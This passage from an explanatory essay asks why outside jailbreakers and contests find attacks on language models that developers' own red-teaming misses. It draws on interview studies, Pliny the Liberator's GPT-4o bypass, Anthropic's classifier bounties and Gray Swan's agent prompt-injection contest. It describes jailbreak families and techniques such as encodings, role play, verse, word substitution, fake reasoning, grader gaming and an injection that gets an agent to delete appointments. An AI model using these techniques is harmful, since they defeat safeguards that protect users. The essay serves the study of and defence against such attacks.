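Later research only partly separates these factors. In *MultiBreak* (2026), conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But all the single prompts came from one attack generator, and a better one might have narrowed the difference. *M2S* (2025) condensed human conversations of this kind into single prompts, which could succeed more often than the originals. The extra turns may therefore have helped people find attacks that also work in a single prompt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method can also succeed more often because it writes better prompts, makes better decisions about when to change direction, or makes more attempts.

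If the people succeeded because of the extra turns, developers could fix much of the problem by having their testing software hold longer conversations. If they succeeded because of their skill, developers would need more people, or software that can do what those people did. In both cases, the standard tests had left out sending a second message, which every chatbot user can do.

The study tested a small model from 2024, without the classifiers and account bans that now protect commercial services, so it doesn't show how today's products would perform.

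### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Rerunning old attacks is a useful way to check whether old weaknesses have come back. But a model can score well just because it recognises the attacks, as Ye and colleagues concluded. The developer may have trained it on them or on similar attacks, or a public list of attacks may have ended up in the training data.

The more basic problem is that the list doesn't change in response to the defence. When the library's assistant refuses a request said to be for a school play, the test moves on to the next item, but a determined reader would ask again and say it was for a puppet show. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) notes that standard safety benchmarks implicitly assume an attacker who never adapts. *GuardVal* (2025) used tests that change during the evaluation and ranked models differently from the fixed benchmarks,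 and it mentions contaminated training data as one possible reason for the difference.

Small changes to an attack can reverse a result. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how two researchers tested circuit breakers, the technique behind RR and CYGNET, by making three changes to an attack that the technique's developers had used in their own evaluation. The success rate rose to 100% on both of the released models. An ordinary customer couldn't use that attack, because it manipulates the model's internals, but the example shows that a good test result can be weak evidence that a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also fully or largely broke 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each.

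Security engineers knew this problem long before language models. Schneier's *Security in the Real World* explains that safety engineering deals with random faults, while security deals with an adversary who deliberately causes the worst failure at the worst time. An average over a fixed set of prompts is a much better measure of random faults than of the risk from such an adversary.

A well-known maxim holds that anyone, however expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". *Schneier's Law* traces the idea to the nineteenth century. Designers who fail to break their own system may only have run out of ideas, because they test it with the same ideas they used to build its defences. One red-teamer whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said this happens to internal testers, who know how their colleagues trained the model. They look for faults that follow from the training method,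 so their attacks become predictable.

The maxim applies less well to a company that also pays outsiders to attack its model, as OpenAI did with Astra, but it still applies to any testing the company designs and runs itself.

### Deadlines, access and unclear purpose

Some attacks go untested even though a developer's staff could have thought of them. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that point is expensive and causes delays. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. In another project, the red team broke into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and the leadership ordered the red team to stop attacking.

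These accounts come from 17 people in one country, some of whom worked on ordinary products such as a virtual try-on app for make-up. They show that such pressure exists but not how common it is at the largest AI companies. Some evidence about OpenAI comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to examine o3, one of the company's reasoning models, whereas GPT-4 had received six months of testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described less thorough work and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the approach reckless. The Financial Times report relied on insiders and concerns a single company more than a year ago.

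Short deadlines also affect which harms testers look for. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. They tended to look for harms they could produce quickly, so harder ones may have gone untested. Specialists usually had more time, and in two cases the testing lasted six or seven months.

Access limits what outsiders can contribute before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving selected organisations early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's chain of thought. Researchers without such an arrangement have a harder time. For the 2026 experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out.

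Unclear purpose is the hardest of these causes to measure. If an exercise has no stated goal, nobody can say afterwards what it failed to cover. The 2024 review found that companies often asked testers only to find "harmful" behaviour, without defining the term. Of the 104 research papers it sorted by kind of risk, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private information.

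Testers can also miss a known attack because they assume someone else has dealt with it. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone whose manager told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. If the engineers had missed one, it would go untested, and an outsider could find it with a web search.

### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly answer that no test covers everything, so they should focus on the failures that would do the most damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft start from possible real-world harms and work back to the attacks that might cause them. They skip attacks that a model is too weak to understand, such as encoded requests sent to a small model. Like OpenAI, they aim to make attacks difficult rather than impossible. They observe that real attackers mostly use simple methods, which is a good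 reason to test those first.

The 2024 review supports part of this reply. If most research is on harms that people disagree about, moving some of it to leaked data or weapons would be an improvement, even if fewer harms were tested.

But the reply justifies leaving out minor harms much better than it justifies leaving out kinds of attack. The red-teamers at Scale AI succeeded by using a format that the automated tests had left out, not by finding a new kind of harm, since all 240 requests came from a public test set. A company that cares most about biological weapons has good reason to test for them with a wider variety of attacks than it uses for any other harm, not only with short English messages.

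Cost is a better justification for testing narrowly. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks of 2024, and a company has to divide its testers among many models and harms. It can pay to test longer conversations or prompts in Zulu once someone has shown that they matter, but it is less clear how it should budget for a strategy that none of its staff has imagined.

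## Third explanation: attackers are many, varied and practised

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can attack it, and some of those people have practised for years as a hobby. A strategy that nobody at the company has imagined may come easily to one of them. On this view, outsiders find more strategies because they are many, varied and practised, and a company could greatly improve its training and tests and still not catch up.

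This explanation combines two separate claims. Some outsiders may be unusually talented at finding jailbreaks, or a large enough crowd may find almost any jailbreak by chance, even if nobody in it is especially talented. The evidence for talent comes mostly from jailbreakers' own accounts of what they do.

### The first jailbreakers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaking online and asked each one who else to interview. The group included professors, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and a few had not gone beyond high school. Some attacked models for a living, but most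 did it in their own time.

The interviews lasted almost an hour on average, and the researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. Inie and her colleagues analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers label passages and then build categories from the labels, instead of testing a prior hypothesis. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages. They stopped at 28 people because further interviews were adding little.

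They identified 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques, in five families. The table describes each family and adds a version for the library's assistant.

| Family | What the attacker does | Library version |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the request, for example into code or a very formal style | Ask for the ending as a database entry |
| Rhetoric | Persuades, distracts, or asks for a little more each time | Ask who has an alibi, then who doesn't |
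| Possible worlds | Describes a world with different rules | Imagine a country where revealing endings is good manners |
| Fictionalizing | Uses a familiar genre or a character | Ask for a forum post by a reader who has just finished the book |
| Stratagems | Exploits how models work, for example by retrying or asking the model for help | Ask the same question ten times |

Much of this reached the research literature later. One interviewee mentioned Base64 months before Wei and colleagues published their tests of it. Another described raising the stakes a little with every message, well over a year before Li and colleagues showed that several defences performed badly in long conversations. A third had got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem, much like the verse requests that Bisconti and colleagues tested in 2025. At least some of the strategies that defences failed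 to anticipate were therefore common knowledge among hobbyists before researchers tested them.

At least one company's red team also learned from the hobbyists. An interviewee on the team said it had begun with an algorithmic framework from academic research, but for the next systems it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

### Play and intuition

Curiosity and fun were the main motives. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one person said. Another described spending an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error" without having planned to test anything. Some also wanted an audience or a job, and many worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. Most non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

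Few of the attackers in the study followed a plan, and most kept no orderly record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. One compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Another described it as magic, in which the opening prompts summon a demon and the later ones bind it to the attacker's will. The study's title comes from this description.

Someone who is playing around, with no goal to report against, can stumble on a kind of attack that a professional's test plan leaves out. One interviewee's plan was a grid with 10 or 20 kinds of attack along one side and characteristics such as race, age and gender along the other, so that testers could try every pairing. A grid is very good at catching combinations that nobody has tried, but somebody has to think of each kind of attack first. Most playing around leads nowhere, though, and a player who keeps no records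 may never learn whether a trick works reliably.

Practice also seems to matter. One interviewee said that much of the skill lay in making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Inie and colleagues conclude that the craft depends on tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to explain it, and that automating the craft would lose something. If they are right, a developer can't acquire the skill just by collecting successful prompts.

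However, the evidence for this is people's descriptions of their own ability. The study didn't measure how often anyone succeeded or compare the interviewees with beginners. Its sampling also favoured people who were visible and keen, so it left out anyone who tried for an evening and gave up. The models of that winter were also easy to jailbreak. One interviewee couldn't remember a single failure, which may be due more to the models' weakness than to his skill.

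### How prompts spread

Most people who jailbreak a model can copy a prompt instead of inventing one. Fortune (April 2023) described prompts circulating through a website called Jailbreak Chat, amid what one observer called "playful hacker behavior". Inie and colleagues summarize work by another research team, which sorted 78 prompts from that site into ten patterns, so many of the prompts shared the same idea. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) also studied prompts that users had shared, in *Do Anything Now*, which is named after a popular persona, usually shortened to DAN, that supposedly has no restrictions.

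Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people with varied expertise to write jailbreak prompts. Some asked the model directly, some adapted existing prompts, and some got an AI model to help. Some people with no computing training succeeded, but participants who rated their jailbreaking knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. This gives some support to the claims that many people can jailbreak models and that knowledge helps. However, self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of skill, and confident people may have succeeded more often because they kept trying for longer.

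Open sharing also helps defenders, because developers can read the same forums. The people interviewed in 2022–23 saw techniques stop working from one week to the next, though the strategies behind them lasted longer.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker is a man who uses the pseudonyms Pliny the Liberator and Pliny the Prompter. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that about four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, he posted a prompt that got past the model's restrictions, which anyone could paste into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. Soon afterwards he published a customised, unrestricted version of the model on OpenAI's own website. OpenAI took it down within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*.

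Pliny said he had never jailbroken anything until about nine months before the interview. He may have started a little earlier, because VentureBeat dates his online community for jailbreakers to May 2023. According to Mythos, a personal wiki and not a strong source, he has no formal training in computer science. He credits his skill to creativity, practice, an eye for patterns and knowing a bit about many subjects.

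He says that when he approaches a new model, he finds out whether it will play roles, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can translate or encode text, and what its standing instructions might be. He is looking for abilities, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization. A developer could list the abilities he checks and work through them, even if jailbreaking feels like "99% intuition and bonding with the model", as the show notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 podcast episode with Pliny, describe it.

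Pliny's persistence may be harder to copy, because a salaried tester with a deadline has less reason to keep going. He told VentureBeat that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that each new jailbreak feels like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side.

The speed of the GPT-4o bypass is less impressive than it looks. Pliny included GPT-4o when VentureBeat asked which models were easiest to jailbreak. The prompt dictated a format for the reply and used disguised spelling. Both techniques resemble methods that Wei and colleagues had tested the year before, so at most the combination was new. Pliny also mentioned attacks that hide text in images or in a single frame of video. Developers are more likely to have overlooked these, since few of the red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed worked mainly on video.

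His repeated success is more striking. VentureBeat credited him with jailbreaking models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well, and he was still announcing jailbreaks in 2026, including a disputed one of Claude Fable 5. A long run of successes on different companies' models is harder to put down to chance than a single one. Still, nobody has published how many attempts he needed, and he doesn't work alone. The podcast's notes mention a Discord server with 40,000 members and a group of 28 hackers, called BT6, that vets its members for skill. The people who trade ideas with him may deserve some of the credit.

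### The headcount argument

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that talent explains the gap. When thousands of people attack a model, whoever first finds a working prompt will look gifted afterwards, even if they were only lucky.

Suppose that each person who attacks a model has a 0.1% chance of hitting on a particular strategy. This number and the others in the example are illustrative. The formula for repeated attempts also works for n people who search independently, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

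1 − (0.999)^n

A company's 50 testers have about a 4.9% chance of finding the strategy. A group of 10,000 outsiders has a chance of over 99.99%, even if none of them is any better than the company's testers. It takes about 700 people to reach even odds.

The company does even worse if its testers think alike. Suppose the 50 testers form ten groups of five, and everyone in a group has the same ideas because they have read the same papers and follow the same instructions. Their chance then falls to that of 10 independent testers, about 1%. Outsiders copy one another too, but even if 10,000 of them are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, they still have a 63% chance.

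The same arithmetic shows that luck alone can make some outsiders look talented. Imagine 1,000 strategies, each as hard to find as this one. Fifty independent testers would find about 49 of them between them, and the 10,000 outsiders would find practically all. The average outsider would find just one, but about 37 would find at least five. About six would find at least six, and they would probably have a following online. A handful of finds is therefore poor evidence of talent, though someone who found 20 would almost certainly have something that the others lacked.

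One weakness of this argument is that it relies on the number of people, when hours may matter more. If 10,000 hobbyists spend two hours each and fifty full-time testers work for four weeks, the hobbyists put in 20,000 hours and the testers 8,000. The hobbyists outnumber the testers 200 to 1 but put in only 2.5 times as many hours, and a company could close that gap by testing for longer. The argument is strong only if each person has a limited stock of ideas, so that a tester's fortieth hour is worth much less than a new tester's first.

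The early history also fits this explanation poorly. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues thought the active scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who swapped ideas in group chats much as improvising actors do. The formula gives twelve people a 1.2% chance of finding the strategy, well below the company's 4.9%. If a dozen people did most of the inventing, either they were far better than average or the models were so weak that almost any idea worked. The dozen may also have been only the visible part of a much larger crowd who tried things and sometimes posted a screenshot. One participant's guess isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

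### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Nobody can count the strategies that are still undiscovered, but there is a way to estimate how often they will turn up. It is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer collects 200 successful attacks and sorts them by strategy. Twelve of them turn out to be the only example of their strategy. The estimate is

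share of further successes using an unseen strategy ≈ 12/200 = 6%

This works because 12 of the 200 attacks each use a strategy that appears in none of the other 199. A randomly chosen attack therefore has a 6% chance of using a strategy that is new to someone who has seen all the rest, and the chance is nearly the same for the next attack to arrive.

The estimate measures only how often undiscovered strategies would appear, not how dangerous they are. The 6% could come from one such strategy or a hundred. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts attacks. Few attacks would be one-offs under 12 broad strategies, but there would probably be more under 35 techniques.

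The more serious limitation is that the estimate holds only if the next attackers resemble the previous ones. Suppose the company's 50 like-minded testers produce 200 successes with only two one-offs. The resulting estimate of 1% applies only to what those same testers would find next, but the company may take it to mean that its search is nearly complete. If 200 successes by outsiders against the same model gave 6%, that would suggest the outsiders were more varied. The company would first have to remove copies, because thousands of people pasting a popular prompt from a forum would make the outsiders look less inventive than they are.

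Inie and colleagues used a similar idea informally to decide when to stop interviewing. They report that the categories in later studies mostly overlapped with theirs, which suggests that hobbyists already knew most of the broad strategies by early 2023. But a new ability can make room for new strategies, so a low estimate for one model may be too low for its successor. For example, a hobbyist in 2022, working with a chatbot that didn't write out any reasoning, could hardly have invented the imitation reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied.

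### Evidence from bug bounties

The records of bug bounties for ordinary software offer a rough check on the headcount argument. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards from 35 public bug bounties on the platform HackerOne. They found that the number of bugs B discovered in a programme rose with the number of researchers h roughly as

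B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with ten times as many researchers therefore had about 12.6 times as many rewarded bug reports, which is more than the headcount formula predicts. If the set of bugs is fixed, each newcomer should add less as the crowd grows, because more of the bugs they find will already have been found. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher influences and attracts others. A more mundane explanation is that large, well-known products both attract more researchers and contain more bugs. The data also record rewards, so people who searched and found nothing may be missing, which would make the link between researchers and bugs look stronger than it is.

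The results for individual researchers are more direct evidence on whether people or hours matter. Researchers quickly ran out of finds in a programme. On the curve fitted by Maillart and colleagues, a researcher's fifth find was only about 5% as common as a first. Later finds earned higher rewards, but not enough to make up for the difficulty, so researchers tended to move on. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme.

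Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each researcher has a particular mix of skills and habits, which helps them find certain bugs but few others. They therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. If jailbreaking works the same way, a company can't make up for a small team by giving it more time.

But some researchers found far more bugs than others. The share who found more than x bugs in one programme fell slowly, as 1/x^1.63, so people who found more than 40 were about 43 times rarer than people who found more than four. If researchers all averaged a few bugs and differed only in luck, almost nobody would reach 40. If the same curve held over the whole range, the top 1% would account for about 17% of the bugs and the top fifth for a little over half, leaving many for everyone else. The paper gives inconsistent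 upper limits for the number of bugs one person finds in one programme, about 40 in the text and about 400 in a figure caption. If the higher limit is right, one exceptional researcher could find most of a programme's bugs.

So the bounties support the headcount argument's conclusion that a crowd finds what a small team will not, but they contradict its assumption that everyone is equally good. It is unclear how much of this applies to jailbreaks, because finding a software bug generally takes programming skill, while anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a jailbreak. The crowd attacking a chatbot is probably larger and less skilled on average than the crowd hunting bugs, and the gap between its best members and the rest could be wider.

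### Telling talent from numbers

Open contests, in which anyone can attack the same models for prizes, could show whether attackers succeed because there are many of them or because some are talented. If numbers explain their success, the prizes should be spread about as widely as luck would spread them. If talent explains it, a few people should win most of the prizes and keep winning when the organisers introduce a model that nobody has practised on.

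The second half of that test matters more than the first. A few people can win most of the prizes in one contest because they spent every evening on it, or because only the first person to break each model is paid. To rule out these explanations, the organisers would need to publish how many attempts each contestant made, including those who won nothing. Then they could compare last year's winners with newcomers who made as many attempts. If practice helps, people's success per attempt should also rise from one contest to the next, on models they haven't seen before.

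It would also help to know which strategies the winners used. If ten people each break a model 20 times with the same three strategies, they show the developer only three things to fix. Someone who succeeds once, with a strategy none of the ten had thought of, may help the developer more despite finishing near the bottom of the table.

If a few people win nearly all the prizes, the obvious response is for a company to hire them. Pliny was already doing paid red-teaming in 2024, though according to Latent Space he and his group have turned down work when they couldn't publish the data. If the prizes are widely spread, hiring any particular winner would achieve little, and the company would need to let many more people attack the model before release. The bug bounties suggest that a company would need to do some of both.

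## The case for outside red-teamers

All three explanations give a developer a reason to bring in outsiders. A company's staff cannot list every gap in a model's training, they tend to test for what they have already defined, and they find few new ideas by working longer. Developers now recruit outsiders through private testing, bounties and open contests, and have published enough results to show what they gain from it.

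### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has had outsiders test its major models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company picks these testers. Staff decide which risks matter most, then look for people who know about them. For GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias in images. They also try to vary the testers' education, age, gender, location and languages.

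Testers' findings depend on which version of the model they get. A model without safeguards shows roughly what a jailbreak could unlock, but it is awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Tools also matter, such as a purpose-built page that displays several replies to one prompt side by side. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions influence testing. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, which should reduce that influence.

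One person's discovery can become a repeatable test. The tester records the prompt, the reply, the kind of harm and how serious it seems. Staff check whether an existing policy covers the case and, if none does, decide whether to write one. The prompt can then be used to generate more tests. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many variations on the testers' prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or rewritten the forbidden ones. OpenAI can rerun a test like this on each new version with little effort.

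Testers who talked to GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated their voices when it replied, without being asked. This wasn't a jailbreak, but a fraudster could use the same ability to impersonate someone. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test to detect when a spoken reply departs from the approved voices. The ability came with speech output, so rerunning attacks on earlier, text-only models couldn't have revealed it.

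Testers got sexually explicit images past the DALL-E systems' safeguards with "visual synonyms", which are harmless descriptions of things that look like what the rules forbid. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

OpenAI chose both examples itself, so they can't show how often outsiders find something that staff would have missed. In a separate project, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its testing of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Even companies with large safety teams apparently leave a lot for a skilled outside team to find.

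### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first trials of its constitutional classifiers give a better idea of how a developer's own tests compare with attacks by outsiders. In the method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and has a language model write requests and replies of each kind. The constitution permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier learns from them to check prompts. Another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

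The first test used software alone. According to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% with them. With the classifiers, Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

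The prompts asked ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic's staff had found on prototypes, and changes such as codes and translation. Some of the techniques were absent from the classifiers' training data, which makes this a better test than repeating familiar attacks. But Anthropic had chosen or generated all of them, so the test couldn't include a strategy that its staff didn't know and its software didn't generate.

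Anthropic also had people attack the classifiers in two trials. For the first, it received 800 applications through HackerOne, the bug-bounty platform, and invited 405 people. The second, in February 2025, was open to anyone.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
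| Forbidden questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants who got every answer | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Invited testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Testers submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six across all their reports.

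The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to release. The best attacks also mostly exploited the grader. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or elicited very long answers that scored well because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The error let through up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the reply.

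In the public challenge, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. This doesn't establish that a crowd works faster or needs fewer hours than selected testers, who had not found one in two months. The public had fewer questions and an automatic grader that gave quick feedback, and the prototype the selected testers faced blocked so much that it may have been a harder target. The count of 339 people also seems to leave out anyone who failed the first question, since Anthropic reports that the same number passed it.

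The strategies that worked best were codes, role play, prompt injection, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. None of these was new in 2025, and Anthropic's automated test had included codes. The outsiders therefore probably contributed persistence and good combinations of known strategies. Both are useful to a developer, but they are weak evidence that outsiders think of strategies that staff never would.

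Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that only a universal jailbreak counted as success in the invited bounty. He thought that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that building a weapon takes many steps. Their illustrative model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then

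0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

But real attackers can retry, change methods for the hard steps and skip what they already know. Two of the four people who cleared the public challenge had no jailbreak that Anthropic considered close to universal, yet they got detailed answers to the same eight questions as the other two. The extra work of doing without one might not matter much to someone planning an attack.

The attacks led to a better defence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two weaknesses of the first version. Attackers could scatter harmless-looking pieces of a harmful request for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its reply, as some entrants in the public challenge had done by replacing words. Anthropic responded with the classifier that reads request and reply together, which more than halved successful attempts by human red-teamers. *Constitutional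 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that HackerOne, UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI helped test versions of the new system. After 1,700 hours, nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### Open competitions

Gray Swan, the security firm whose prompt injections OpenAI used to test Astra, runs contests in which anyone can attack models for prizes. In March and April 2025 it held one with UK AISI, which judged disputed entries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models worked as agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, attackers had to get a model acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, and in another, they had to plant a message that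 made a calendar assistant delete a user's appointments.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan (2025) gives rates for each model, from 1.47% of chats for a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Yet every model failed at least once in every type of scenario.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a repeatable test and ran it on 19 models. Most models, including two that hadn't been in the contest, failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models transferred best to others. A single template, with only the forbidden task changed, worked in 45–58% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models. The 62,000 successful attacks therefore rely on a much smaller number of distinct ideas.

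At least one of those ideas was recent. Entrants imitated a model's own reasoning so that it would treat a request as already approved, a year before Ye and colleagues published their explanation of why this works. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its early reasoning model, only about six months before the contest, so outsiders had quickly turned a new ability into an attack. This is the best evidence from these contests that outsiders bring new ideas, but it isn't proof, because companies don't publish everything their own testers try.

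Gray Swan's results also help answer whether outsiders succeed through talent or numbers. The top five entrants tied at 924 "unique breaks". If a unique break is one model failing in one scenario, 924 is exactly 44 scenarios on 21 models, so the leaders had probably broken nearly every model in every scenario. The next five had between 835 and 910. These ten people, about 0.5% of the entrants, account for at least 14% of all successes, if each unique break also counts towards the total. The curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to software bug bounties would give the top 0.5% about 13%.

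Effort alone probably doesn't explain the leaders' scores. At the average success rate, 924 breaks would take about 27,000 attempts, or roughly 900 a day for the whole month, so the leaders must have succeeded much more often than average. A talent for inventing attacks may explain part of this, but an entrant could also have adapted one good template to many models. We can't distinguish the two from the number of breaks, and the difference matters because a developer would learn much more from ten new templates than from 924 uses of one.

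Contestants also exploited the judges, as Anthropic's testers had. In one scenario, they had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One contestant got it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times, and the automatic judge accepted this.

Developers evidently find such contests worthwhile. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions a three-week public bounty on finished agent products, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several developers.

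### Who takes part, and on what terms

Outside red-teamers cost companies little. Anthropic's invited bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of attack. The public challenge paid about $15 per estimated hour, all of it to four winners, and offered no money until Anthropic announced prizes on the third day. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reported criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security work. The Gray Swan contest paid 161 people from $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack.

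Pay like this mostly attracts people who enjoy the work or hope it leads to a job. Gray Swan offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, and it offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at the firm and at UK AISI. This brings in beginners, but it also turns some of the best outsiders into insiders. Specialists in biology or chemical weapons, the fields developers worry about most, have less reason to enter.

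Selection narrows the group further. Anthropic sensibly chose its invited testers partly for their ethical judgement, and malicious attackers don't apply to be testers. Ahmad and colleagues add that outside testers may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business from seeing a model early. They also warn that reading harmful material all day can hurt testers psychologically, especially people from the groups it targets.

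Outside testers also get little time. OpenAI's o3 was added to the Gray Swan contest near the end and was tested in about 14,000 chats, compared with about 100,000 for GPT-4o. The Financial Times reported that other testers had only days to examine o3. A developer that gives outsiders only a few days will mostly learn about attacks they had already prepared.

Secrecy also limits the benefit of outside testing. A tester may discover a jailbreak that few people know, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access rules and control over information. But if the tester can't discuss the jailbreak, other researchers can't check it or warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

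### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

People who test a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, most leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, even for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system plagiarised existing images.

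The group of 23 researchers drew on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. Some avoided the more dangerous topics for fear of reprisals. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, because a researcher who downloads a model has no account to lose. The sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so fear may deter more research than Longpre and colleagues could see.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises to outside researchers. A **legal safe harbour** is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Those rules would require researchers to protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly, and keep details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A **technical safe harbour** is a promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts, backed by an appeals process. The company should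 not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta were the only judges under their policies at the time.

One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could judge afterwards, so anyone who misused a jailbreak would lose that protection. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to stop someone who keeps asking about nerve agents. For this problem, they propose letting universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

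That would help academics more than hobbyists, who often have no university to vouch for them. An appeals process would still help them, but only after a company had suspended them. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines or pass laws.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Other companies have moved in the same direction. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products. Of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

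### Where to report a jailbreak

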